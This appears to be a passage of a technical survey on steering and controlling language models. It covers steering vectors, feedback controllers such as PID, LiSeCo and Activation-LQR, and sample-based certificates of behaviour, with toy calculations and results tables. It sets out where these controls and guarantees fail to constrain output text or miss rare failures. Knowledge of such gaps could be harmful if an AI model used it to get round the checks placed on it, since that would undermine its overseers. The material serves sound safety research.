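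Null spaces can't explain these vectors. The average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal, but if α·J·v described their effects, it would have had the same effect as the individual vectors, since J·(v1 + v2)/2 = (J·v1 + J·v2)/2. The vectors were also much longer than the original, and when the author shortened some of them to its length, they stopped working. Under the first-order formula, they would have kept a proportionate share of their effect. The vectors' effects evidently depend on the network's nonlinear behaviour, so steering vectors can fail to be unique for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

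The average of the first three vectors made the model begin to answer the question about bombs, rather than write code or respond as it did without steering. An operator who had tested each vector separately would have labelled all three "write code" and had no warning of this. The author considered two explanations but was not convinced that either was fully right. One is that the network stores common concepts redundantly, and the other is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they are unlike anything the network normally computes.

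### Does a direction keep its meaning?

People who expect a vector to behave predictably often have the linear representation hypothesis in mind. Hewitt uses a careful statement of it from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, which makes two claims. *Composition as addition* means that the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. For example, it represents informal feedback as the vector for "feedback" plus the vector for "informal". *Intensity as scaling* means that the length of the vector represents how strong a feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. If both claims held for any vector that steers, an operator could predict that doubling the strength would give more of the same behaviour and that adding two vectors would give both behaviours.

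Hewitt trained vectors for which neither prediction holds. In the first experiment, a single direction steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and for none of the other three tasks at that strength. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer for a different task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

A purely linear system can't do this, because changing α multiplies every effect by the same factor. A slightly curved one can. Suppose that the scores for two tasks depend on the strength as

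task 1: α·(2 − α)

task 2: α·(α − 1)/2

At α = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, and at α = 2 they are 0 and 1. Someone who measured only very small strengths would find scores of about 2α and −α/2 and conclude that the vector works against task 2. For the second experiment, suppose the scores for three tasks are h1·(1 − h2), h2·(1 − h1) and h1·h2. If the activations start at zero, adding (1, 0) produces only the first behaviour, adding (0, 1) only the second, and adding both only the third.

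Hewitt sees no reason to accept the objection that these vectors, which gradient descent found because he asked for them, are less natural than a difference of averages or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. He argues that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better and with fewer side effects. He invites anyone who considers the distinction essential to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes his examples, which he allows may be possible.

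That is a good answer to anyone who would trust a vector because of how it was made. But Hewitt trained one vector to do four things, so his result doesn't show how often a vector trained for one thing will also do another. The average of the three code vectors suggests that this can happen by accident, since nobody trained that average to do anything. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. His experiments count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, and against relying on linearity where nobody has checked it.

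Another way to test whether steering vectors capture concepts is to look for the concepts inside them. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, made by four methods, and decomposed each one into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the right concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was no better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost at right angles to the matching features. These results count against the steering vectors only if the autoencoder's features are the network's real representations. If they are not, the results show that steering vectors and the autoencoder locate concepts differently, and both could be wrong.

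### Changing a state or pushing an answer

A representation is something the network itself uses, so a more direct test is to change it and see whether later computation uses the changed value. To make this test possible, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. Every state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order.

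The researchers edited the activations at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, making them look like those for the opposite bit, and left the text unchanged. A model that computes from these activations should apply the next move to the edited state. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules for the moves and in 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match. The edit had therefore given the model a new state to work from rather than simply inserting an answer.

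Shih and colleagues then looked at function vectors, a common type of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the first set of rules, a function vector produced the target state in 64 percent of new cases, compared with 80 percent for the direct edit, so the two interventions would have looked much alike to someone who checked only the answers. But at most 13 percent of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation space that the direct edit had used.

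They also tested whether function vectors recreate the activations that a model naturally has when it does a task. The tasks were translating English into Spanish in a Llama model and changing verbs from the present to the past tense in a Qwen model. Each prompt contained scrambled examples, so that the model could not tell from them what to do, and for comparison there was a version with the examples in order. Effects are relative to copying the final token's activations from the ordered prompt at the steering layer and every later one:

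| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activations from the ordered prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

At the strength where it worked, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including the function vector for a different task, worked slightly better than the correct one. In Llama, none of the alternatives had much effect. Researchers therefore have to measure how specific a vector is to its task in each model.

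These results come from one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose each layer because steering worked well there. The natural representation of the task may be spread over other tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation could not have worked. Still, the experiments show that a vector can produce the right answers without reproducing the activation the model would normally have at that point. The direct edit also shows that researchers can sometimes identify a representation, although here they had trained the model on a task whose rules they knew.

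Sometimes a steering vector raises the score on the intended task by making the model do a different one. The forum post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* extracts function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B that are meant to move a month forward by k months. For some of them, it uses only examples drawn from September to December. The extraction was highly reproducible, with cosines above 0.99 between vectors from separate halves of the prompts. Adding the vectors tripled the model's accuracy, from 8 to 26 percent. But 95 percent of the answers named a month next to the one in the question, whatever k was. Such answers are correct or nearly correct when k is 0, 1 or 11, which raised the average and hid the failure on the other shifts.

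So a reproducible vector may not be the intended one. But the researchers found the mistake by reading the outputs and scoring them against the rival task, without examining any representation. Supporters of the behavioural view can fairly count this as a success for better testing, though it depended on someone noticing what the rival task was.

### When a direction can be identified

Steering results alone may not single out a direction, but researchers can also use other evidence, such as how activations differ between texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairs of texts can be enough to single one out, even if nobody knows which concepts differ within each pair.

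Suppose some pairs of descriptions differ only in colour and others only in shape. Each difference in activations is then a multiple of a colour vector, c, or a shape vector, s. An autoencoder could rebuild all these differences from c + s and c − s, but it would need both vectors for each difference. If training forces it to use as few vectors as possible for each difference, it has to use c and s. If colour and shape always changed together, in varying proportions, the differences would fill a plane, and any two independent vectors in that plane would work equally well.

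More than one concept can change in each pair. If there are three concepts and exactly two change in each pair, the differences lie in three planes, and each concept's vector lies along the line where two of the planes meet. In general, each concept must stay fixed in some pairs, and every other concept must change in at least one of those pairs. The proof also assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts, that the vectors of the changing concepts are linearly independent, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The researcher must set the number of vectors and the degree of sparsity correctly. Under these conditions, the method recovers every vector except for its length and label, and an operator can find the label by steering with the vector.

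This doesn't contradict Venkatesh and Kurapath, because the two results use different data. In the three-number example, no one can distinguish (2, 1, 0) from (0, −1, 2) by their outputs on the first prompt, but differences between texts might show that only the first corresponds to a concept. If adding the vector gives exactly the activations that some real text would produce, the later layers will compute what they would for that text, so the operator can predict the vector's effect by writing the text and running the model on it. At 26 or 77 times the natural difference, probably no such text exists.

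Joshi and colleagues measured concept recovery in Gemma-2-2B by how well the learned dimensions correlate with known concept labels, where 1 is perfect. On a simple dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. On prompts about refusal, which matter more for safety, it scored only 0.62, and the best ordinary autoencoder scored 0.61. Better recovery usually came with better steering, but when the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions than there were concepts, steering became more accurate even though the recovery score fell substantially.

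The linearity assumption is the most open to doubt. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tries to avoid assuming linearity by deriving identifiability from how language models learn to predict the next token. Hewitt's experiments don't directly refute the assumption, because they concern how later layers respond to an added vector, while the theorem requires linearity in how texts produce activations. A network's activations could depend linearly on the text even if its later layers respond nonlinearly to an added vector.

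Variety in the data also helps. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) divide their data into "environments", such as direct requests and requests disguised as role-play. They fit one direction that all environments share, plus a correction for each environment at right angles to it. For example, if harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 1) in one environment and by (1, −1) in the other, the shared direction is (1, 0) and the corrections point along (0, 1) and (0, −1). Karlekar and colleagues prove that their method recovers both the shared direction and the corrections under a simple statistical model in which the environment-specific deviations average to zero.

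That condition limits what anyone can conclude, because if the harmful requests in every environment contain swearing, swearing becomes part of the shared direction, and more data from those environments won't remove it. Karlekar and colleagues also point out that a model may genuinely encode the same concept differently in different contexts. There is then no single direction to find, and forcing one on the data loses information. In their experiments on grammar, refusal and toxicity, the corrections could improve steering when the operator knew which environment a prompt came from.

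### What non-uniqueness costs

An operator who has tested a vector at one strength, by itself, on a representative sample of prompts can still rely on the result even if other vectors would have done equally well, because the test measured the effect of the vector they are using.

The problem arises when the operator relies on a vector outside the conditions of the test. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 2) produce the same outputs on the first prompt but differ in the sign of an output on the second. Hewitt's direction has a different effect when its strength changes, and the code vectors have a different effect when someone mixes them. In each case, many vectors fit the test results but behave differently elsewhere, so the results give no basis for predicting that behavior. Steering may often carry over to new inputs, but the operator has to measure whether it does. The operator cannot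 infer this from the claim that the vector "is" the model's representation of honesty, because success in the test did not establish that claim.

An operator with access to the weights can avoid part of this problem without identifying the network's representations. The operator can compute J on each test prompt and remove from v any component in the null space that these matrices share. On the first prompt in the example, this leaves (1, 0, 1), the shortest vector that raises the outputs by 2 and 1. The removed component had no effect in the test and could only have caused unexpected changes on other prompts. A shorter vector also gives a tighter bound on the change in the outputs on other prompts, which is at most the vector's length times the largest amplification by J. The shortest vector isn't necessarily the network's own representation, and on the second prompt it raises the outputs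 by 2 and 0, which differs from the effect of either of the other vectors.

The evidence best supports the view that how much an operator must know depends on the goal. An operator can lower a measured score under tested conditions without identifying the network's representations, as the behavioural view holds, and the best-performing vectors may be poor guides to what the network represents. The model-based view is right that success in a test does not justify trusting a vector under untested conditions. However, a bound on the network's response could justify some of that trust without identification, as in robust control.

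An experiment could show how much identifying representations helps with control. Researchers would collect vectors of similar length that steer equally well in one test, and clearly better than no steering. Some would come from methods like those of Joshi and colleagues or have passed a test like the hidden-bit edit, and the rest would be arbitrary. The researchers would then compare the two groups at other strengths, in combination and on new tasks. If the first group behaved more predictably, operators would have a practical reason to look for representations. If not, their effort would be better spent on wider tests and tighter bounds.

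## What do feedback controllers for language models guarantee?

Several groups have derived bounds for steered language models, as control theorists usually do for the systems they study. Their methods calculate each adjustment to the model's activations from an error, rather than adding a fixed vector, and their theorems limit how large that error can remain. Examples include LiSeCo (2024), PID steering (October 2025) and Activation-LQR (April 2026). The theorems for all three methods apply to activations rather than to the generated text, which is what operators care about.

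### The error that proportional steering leaves

PID controllers, which engineers use in everything from factories to aircraft, add up three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on the latest change in the error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* argues that popular steering methods have only the first term. In these methods, the operator adds a multiple of a difference of means, for example between harmless and harmful prompts. If the harmless average is the target, this difference is the error, and adding K times the error is proportional control with layers as time steps. The error then changes from layer to layer as

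e(k+1) = A·e(k) − A·u(k) + w(k)

where A is the layer's average Jacobian, u is the added vector, and w is a disturbance that collects whatever the average Jacobian leaves out, such as differences between individual prompts.

A toy version with a single number shows the weakness of the proportional term. Suppose that the error shrinks by a tenth at each step, that a disturbance adds 0.1, and that the controller subtracts K times the error:

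e(t+1) = (0.9 − K)·e(t) + 0.1

Without control, the error e settles at 1. With K = 0.4, it settles at 0.2, because any smaller error would produce a push too weak to offset the disturbance. A larger K reduces the settled error, which is 0.1/(0.1 + K), but the rule is stable only while K is below 1.9, so the settled error always stays above 0.05. At K = 2, the factor is −1.1, so the error changes sign at every step and grows without limit.

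In the paper's equation, the layer also acts on the correction, so the factor would be 0.9·(1 − K), and K = 0.4 would leave an error of about 0.22. The paper proves more generally that, with a suitable K, a bounded disturbance produces a bounded error, but that if the disturbance settles at a nonzero value, so does the error.

### What the integral term can cancel

As the internal model principle requires, the remedy is an integrator, a running total s of past errors:

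s(t+1) = s(t) + e(t)

e(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.4)·e(t) − 0.1·s(t) + 0.1

The only resting point is e = 0 and s = 1. If the error e starts at 1, it crosses zero at the fourth step, overshoots to −0.16 at the seventh, and stays within 0.01 of zero from the fifteenth onward.

The derivative term is meant to reduce such overshoot, and it does in the paper's plots. But in the toy system, a derivative term with a gain of 0.2 raises the overshoot from 0.16 to 0.17, because the error falls more slowly and the total has longer to build up.

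In a real network, the theorem holds only if the gains are small enough, compared with how strongly the layers amplify changes, to keep the loop stable. Even then, the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that a push can reach through the layer. For example, if a layer passes on only the first of two coordinates, the controller can cancel a disturbance to the first but not one that appears in the second, however large the running total becomes.

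The number of layers also matters. The toy system took fifteen steps to settle, which is about half the number of layers in many small language models. In the paper's tests on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the error levelled off above zero under the proportional rule, and the integral term brought it close to zero.

### Measurements made in advance

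The error in these theorems is an average over training prompts. If one harmful prompt misses the target by +1 and another by −1, the average error is zero and the controller corrects neither.

The controller also makes its measurements before anyone uses the model. It runs through the layers on the training prompts, then computes and stores a vector for each layer. When a user sends a new prompt, the model adds the stored vectors regardless of its activations. Skifstad and colleagues object that this is effectively open-loop control. In the toy system, suppose the disturbance was 0.1 in training but is 0.3 on a new prompt. The stored pushes settle at 0.1, so 0.2 goes uncorrected at every step and the error climbs to 2. A controller that measured the error on the new prompt would bring it back to zero.

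PID steering can still work well in practice. In the paper's tests, it cut the share of toxic replies from 4.17 to 0.51 percent on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 percent on Llama3-8B. The best earlier methods reached 0.68 and 1.21 percent, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.8 on Llama3-8B. But when Skifstad and colleagues tried PID steering on Qwen-2.5-14B, 3.52 percent of replies were toxic, compared with 3.26 percent without steering. Removing the steady error in the average activations evidently does not determine how much toxicity falls.

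### A region that a classifier calls safe

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) distinguishes steering, which nudges a model in some direction, from control, which guarantees that something stays within stated limits. Its method measures activations as the model generates text, so it is feedback control.

The operator first needs a set of texts with toxicity scores, which can come from an existing classifier. At each layer, the operator records the activations x at the last token and trains a probe that predicts the score as σ(W·x). Here W is a vector of weights, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The operator then chooses a limit p. Whenever the probe's score exceeds p during generation, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings it down to p:

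θ = [(ln(p/(1 − p)) − W·x) / |W|²]·W

If the score is already at or below p, the controller adds nothing.

For example, let W = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5). Then W·x = 5 and the probe's score is 0.993. If the limit is 0.1, W·x has to fall to ln(1/9), which is about −2.20. The formula gives θ = (−0.86, −1.15), which moves x to about (0.14, −0.65), where the score is 0.1. Lu and colleagues used the same operation, called activation capping, to keep models close to their assistant persona. Their direction comes from a difference of averages instead of a trained probe.

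Substituting θ into the probe proves that the score ends up within the limit. This holds for every prompt and needs no assumption about how the layers work, because the controller reads each activation and can move it anywhere. Finding the smallest total push across all layers would be much harder, because each push affects the later layers nonlinearly. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore minimise the push at each layer separately. The total may be larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. In their tests on three models, the probe scores landed in whatever range they had chosen.

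### From the probe's score to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso also state that the guarantee would extend to the output if, for every possible activation, the probe's score equaled the score of the output that the remaining layers produce from it. Toxicity would then depend on a single direction at that layer, and no change perpendicular to W could affect it. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold.

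The probes were right about 90 percent of the time for toxicity and 80 percent for sentiment. That accuracy was measured on activations from ordinary texts, but the controller creates different ones. Steering gives a toxic text's activation the probe score of a harmless text but leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to W. Few ordinary texts are likely to produce this combination, so the probe's accuracy on them is a poor guide to what the model will write next.

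Lower limits consistently led to fewer toxic or negative replies, but even the strictest limits didn't eliminate them.

Steering from English into Spanish shows the gap more clearly, because the output language is easy to recognize. Cheng and Amo Alonso applied the method to different layers of Llama-3-8B and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each text was Spanish. The average probability was 0.40 when they controlled only the last layer, 0.78 with only the middle layer, and 0.99 with every layer from the eighth on. The same guarantee applied at every controlled layer in all three cases, so it can't by itself explain why the results differ.

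Gemma-2-2B reached 0.91 on prompts similar to those used in training and 0.29 on prompts containing program code. On unfamiliar prompts, it often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. A probe trained only to tell English from Spanish might well classify French as Spanish, in which case the controller's guarantee held even though the output was in the wrong language.

LiSeCo still has the advantage of changing activations only when its probe detects a problem. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that it preserved the quality of texts that were already harmless, which some methods that always intervene did not.

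### Planning with the layers' Jacobians

LiSeCo corrects each layer's score without accounting for how later layers will transform the correction. Activation-LQR, by Skifstad and colleagues, uses the layers' Jacobians to predict these later effects and compute its corrections accordingly.

It starts from the usual difference of means. At layer k, the average activations on benign and toxic prompts differ by a vector of length μ(k) and direction v(k). The strength of the feature in an activation z(k) is the component v(k)·z(k), and the controller's target for it, which Skifstad and colleagues call the linear feature setpoint, is

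β*(k) = λ·μ(k)

The factor μ(k) scales the target to each layer, because activations are much larger in some layers than in others. The operator chooses λ, but its value alone doesn't determine how close the target is to the benign average. For example, if the component averages 5 on benign prompts and 3 on toxic ones, then μ = 2, and λ = 1 sets a target of 2, which is further from the benign average than the toxic average is. Reaching the benign average would take λ = 2.5. Operators therefore have to tune λ by testing its effects.

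The next step is to approximate the network by a linear system:

δz(k+1) ≈ A(k)·δz(k) + u(k)

Here δz is the deviation from the average benign activations and A(k) is the layer's Jacobian at that average. Engineers call such a system time-varying because its matrix changes from step to step. Linear-quadratic control then finds the gains K(k) that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes, working backwards from the last layer. While the model is writing, the controller applies

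u(k) = (β*(k) − v(k)·z(k))·K(k)·v(k)

The term in brackets is the feature error, which the controller measures at each layer for each new token. The vector K(k)·v(k) is fixed in advance. It doesn't have to point in the same direction as v(k), because a change in another direction may have more of the desired effect after the later layers have processed it.

This controller leaves some error by design. Suppose one layer is left, it multiplies deviations by 1.2, and the operator weights errors and pushes equally. A deviation of 1 becomes 1.2. The push u that minimises (1.2 − u)² + u² is 0.6, which removes half of the deviation. LiSeCo would remove the whole deviation if the target were zero.

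### How similar the Jacobians are

Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them, because computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be far too slow. Reusing them is reasonable only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way on different prompts, a property they call local linearity.

A test on Gemma-2-2B compared 50 Jacobians at each layer using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts about a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. These scores were well above those of random matrices, but Jacobians with a score of 0.5 can still differ considerably.

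The score also compares only the output directions and sizes of a layer's strongest responses, not the inputs that produce them. Suppose one matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to zero, while another sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. They would get a perfect score of 1, although a push that works on the first has no effect on the second. A real layer's Jacobians probably differ less than this between prompts, because the layer adds its result to the activations it received, which gives all its Jacobians a common part. Still, a high score doesn't prove that the same gains will suit every prompt.

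### What the tracking bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the deviation at layer k:

|δz(k)| ≤ |Φ(k,1)|·|δz(1)| + Σ |Φ(k,i+1)|·(|ε(i)| + ½·L(i)·|δz(i)|²)

The sum runs over the layers before k. The matrix Φ(k,i) is the product of the steered matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1, so it describes how much of a deviation at layer i survives to layer k. The term ε(i) accounts for average activations not exactly following the path the network would compute. L(i) measures how strongly layer i curves away from its linear approximation.

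Suppose each steered layer halves deviations, ε is 0.05 and L is 0.2. A deviation of 1 is then at most 0.65 after one layer, 0.42 after two and 0.28 after three, and the bound approaches 0.10. But if the deviation starts at 6, the curvature term adds more than the halving removes and the bound keeps growing, to 6.65 and then 7.80, so the theorem gives a useful bound only for activations that start near the average.

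The bound is also hard to use as a guarantee for Activation-LQR because nobody knows L exactly. Skifstad and colleagues estimated it from the largest values in a sample of runs. The error stayed below the resulting bound in the ten runs they plotted, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a prompt with stronger curvature than those in the sample.

The proof also assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation, but the implemented controller responds only to the part along v. Suppose a layer multiplies two coordinates of the deviation by 1.2. Full feedback with a gain of 0.7 lowers both factors to 0.5. Feedback along v = (1, 0) lowers only the first, so a deviation in the second coordinate would still grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer, or about sixfold over ten layers.

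A corollary bounds the error in the feature itself, but it assumes the average benign activations already have the target strength. In the example with averages of 5 and 3, this is true only for λ = 2.5. LiSeCo's simple guarantee is therefore stronger for the measured feature.

### What the controllers achieve, and at what cost

Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that measures the feature on each new prompt but makes no use of Jacobians. Comparing it with the other methods helps to separate what feedback contributes from what planning contributes. Their results for Qwen-2.5-14B include the following, where perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text, so that lower values usually mean more fluent writing:

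| Method | Toxic replies (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.26 | 79.40 | 8.30 |
| Activation addition (fixed vector) | 0.16 | 61.16 | 10.81 |
| PID steering, stored vectors | 3.52 | 78.46 | 8.99 |
| PID with live measurements | 0.60 | 78.64 | 8.17 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.12 | 78.52 | 9.01 |

Activation-LQR produced 1.2 toxic replies per thousand, compared with 1.6 for plain activation addition. This difference is not meaningful, because repeated runs of either method varied by more. But Activation-LQR did much less damage to the model's other abilities, lowering its MMLU score by less than one point, compared with 18 points for activation addition.

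Live measurement accounts for much of the improvement over stored vectors on this model. The Jacobians, which describe how the layers respond, seem to matter most when steering is strong. On Llama-3.2-1B, both live controllers cut toxic replies to 0.04 percent, but the PID version raised perplexity from 8.9 to 192, while Activation-LQR raised it only to 11.9. The PID version reduced toxicity more at low settings of λ, but made most of the models incoherent at high ones. The Jacobians therefore helped limit side effects more than they helped reduce toxicity.

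The same method reduced general performance more when the aim was truthfulness. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but its MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4. Activation-LQR also slowed Qwen-2.5-14B from about 32 tokens per second to 22 and needed 4.7 gigabytes of extra memory to store its feedback gains.

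### When the feature moves and the behaviour does not follow

These controllers can set the activations to any value, so the model is trivially controllable in the textbook sense. We therefore learn little about the model from a proof that a controller can bring a feature to its target value. How the feature is connected to what the model does is still uncertain.

Suppose the activations are z = (0.2, 0.9) and the controller steers along v = (1, 0) until the feature equals 1. It adds 0.8 to the first coordinate, which gives (1, 0.9), and the feature error is now exactly zero. Suppose also that some behaviour depends on the activations through w·z:

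| Behaviour depends on | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.84 | 1.32 | +0.48 |
| w = (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| w = (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The controller's measurements are identical in all three cases. In the second case, the behaviour moves in the wrong direction, and a better controller would only make it do so consistently. An integral term doesn't help, because it removes errors in the feature and none remain. Planning with Jacobians doesn't help either if the plan aims at the same feature.

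If the behaviour is linear, a push along direction v changes it by the size of the push times w·v, where w is the direction the behaviour depends on. The operator knows v but usually not w, and passing one test doesn't show that the two are the same, because many directions can pass it. Skifstad and colleagues found such a gap between v and w when they moved a feature connected with refusal. Some models stopped refusing but still didn't do what the user had asked.

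An operator can guarantee limits on behaviour without learning what either coordinate represents, by knowing how the behaviour responds over a stated range of activations. Here, it is enough to know w and the limits on the second coordinate, which the controller doesn't measure. If that coordinate always lies between 0.8 and 1, then holding the feature at 1 keeps the first behaviour between 1.24 and 1.40 and the second between 0.04 and 0.20.

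### A test with robots

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, July 2026) adapts Activation-LQR to models that predict how a scene will change and choose a robot's movements. The outcomes are simulated physical events, such as a robot putting two objects in a basket. Deciding whether such an event happened depends much less on judgment than deciding whether a text is toxic, even when a classifier makes the decision about toxicity.

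The robots failed more often when the researchers turned the camera, moved the gripper's starting position or added noise to the images. Hong and colleagues recorded activations with and without each disturbance and steered the model towards the undisturbed ones. Because these models have very large activations, the controller works in a small subspace that captures most of the difference. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the three models they tested:

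| Model and disturbance | No steering | Activation addition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Feedback helped Cosmos-Policy against all three disturbances, although the fixed vector did better against image noise. Each Cosmos-Policy figure is an average over 150 trials with a standard error of about four points, so the differences of nine or ten points between the two steering methods could be partly due to chance. The gain from 26.7 percent to either steered result is much too large to be explained by chance.

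LingBot-VA hardly benefited. Hong and colleagues had expected this, because a flat boundary did not separate its disturbed and undisturbed activations nearly as well as it did in Cosmos-Policy. Feedback mainly avoided harm in LingBot-VA, since the push shrinks as the feature nears its target, whereas the fixed vector lowered the model's performance by 21 points under image noise. But a controller helps little if the feature it tracks is uninformative, however accurate the tracking. Across models and tasks, better separation went with larger gains from steering, so operators can run a simple check of separation before they build a controller.

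### How much knowledge the guarantees require

The evidence again favours the view that how much an operator must know depends on the goal. To keep a probe's score within limits, an operator needs only the probe and access to the activations, and LiSeCo's guarantee then holds on every prompt. The behavioural view is right that this doesn't require identifying a representation. To guarantee anything about the text, the operator must also know how the text depends on activations that the controller has altered. None of the three methods provides that knowledge, which is the best argument here for the model-based view, although a reliable bound on how the text responds would be enough.

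Researchers could test how achievable such a bound is by evaluating probes on steered activations instead of ordinary ones. For a stated class of prompts, they would hold the probe's score at several values, let the model write, and record the largest gap between the probe's score and the score of the finished text. If the gap stayed small even when other people searched for prompts that widened it, a limit on the feature would be a credible limit on the behaviour. If the gap did not stay small, researchers should look for a better feature to measure, because better controllers would not help.

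## What can be guaranteed from inputs and outputs alone?

Controllers such as LiSeCo and Activation-LQR read and change a model's activations, so only someone who has the weights can use them. Many operators can only send prompts and receive replies. If they could certify a model's behaviour from those prompts and replies, safety would not require knowledge of representations or anything else inside the network. In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released GenCtrl, a toolkit that produces such certificates.

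### Reachable and controllable sets

At each turn of a dialogue, the operator chooses an input and a fixed program measures the reply, for example by scoring its formality.

The *reachable set* after t turns contains every measured value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce from a given opening prompt. The *controllable set* is the overlap of the reachable sets of all opening prompts. One strange opening prompt could leave this overlap empty. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of the opening prompts. (This α has nothing to do with steering strength.)

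Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the toolkit estimates these sets by sampling. If the measurement is a continuous score, the operator divides it into bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1 for a score between 0 and 1.

### How many conversations are enough

For a single opening prompt, the operator decides how to draw inputs at random, runs m independent conversations and lists the bins in which the replies land. With probability at least 1 − δ, the list includes every bin that a random conversation hits with probability p or more, provided that

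m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

N is the number of bins, p is the smallest probability the operator cares about, and δ is the accepted risk that the list is incomplete. One conversation misses a bin of probability p with probability 1 − p, so m conversations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N·(1 − p)^m, and the formula makes this no larger than δ.

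Nothing about the model appears in the formula, so it applies equally to a small chatbot and a very large one, and to dialogues of any length. If the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe" and the operator wants 95 percent confidence, then N = 2, δ = 0.05, and the numbers are:

| Smallest probability covered | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 72 |
| 1 percent | 368 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,688 |
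| One in a million | About 3.7 million |

In a worked example about toxicity, with N = 8, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, Cheng and colleagues call for 2,204 samples, but the theorem requires 5,073. The example seems to mix base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 samples, the proof guarantees only that the chance of missing a bin is at most 88 percent.

To estimate the controllable set, the operator repeats the procedure for k random opening prompts and keeps the bins that turn up every time. The theorem requires

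k ≥ log(ε·δ) / log(1 − α)

where δ is again an accepted risk and ε limits the error from bins that the estimate wrongly includes, each weighted by the share of opening prompts that reach it. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, k is 57. A bin that only 90 percent of opening prompts can reach would survive 57 of them with probability 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025.

Because either theorem's guarantee can fail, the operator has to divide the 5 percent risk between them. For ten bins and p = 0.05, the division that needs the fewest conversations uses about 61 opening prompts with 203 conversations each. That is roughly 12,400 conversations, which is practical for most models.

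The controllability theorem has a gap because its proof assumes that an outcome appears in the samples only if its probability is at least p. Suppose p is 5 percent, and an outcome has a probability of 6 percent from half of the opening prompts and 4 percent from the rest. Only half of the prompts count as reaching the outcome, but it would almost certainly appear from all 61 sampled prompts. The gap matters little to someone who wants to produce the outcome, since every sampled prompt did lead to it.

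### What a clean sample shows about rare failures

If an operator runs 368 conversations and all of them are safe, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But a model that fails on average once in 200 conversations would pass this test about 16 percent of the time, and at a million conversations a day it would fail about 5,000 times. A failure that occurs on average once in a million conversations would have only a 0.04 percent chance of appearing in the test.

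An operator who cares only about the unsafe outcome can set N = 1, which lowers the requirement slightly, to 299 clean conversations for a rate of 1 percent, about 3 million for one in a million, and in general about 3/p for a rate of p. To show that a model will probably not fail even once in its next billion conversations, the operator would have to test it on more than a billion. No formula can avoid this, because if the failure rate is one in a billion, there is a 37 percent chance that a billion test conversations are all clean, and nobody who sees only those conversations could tell the model from one that never fails.

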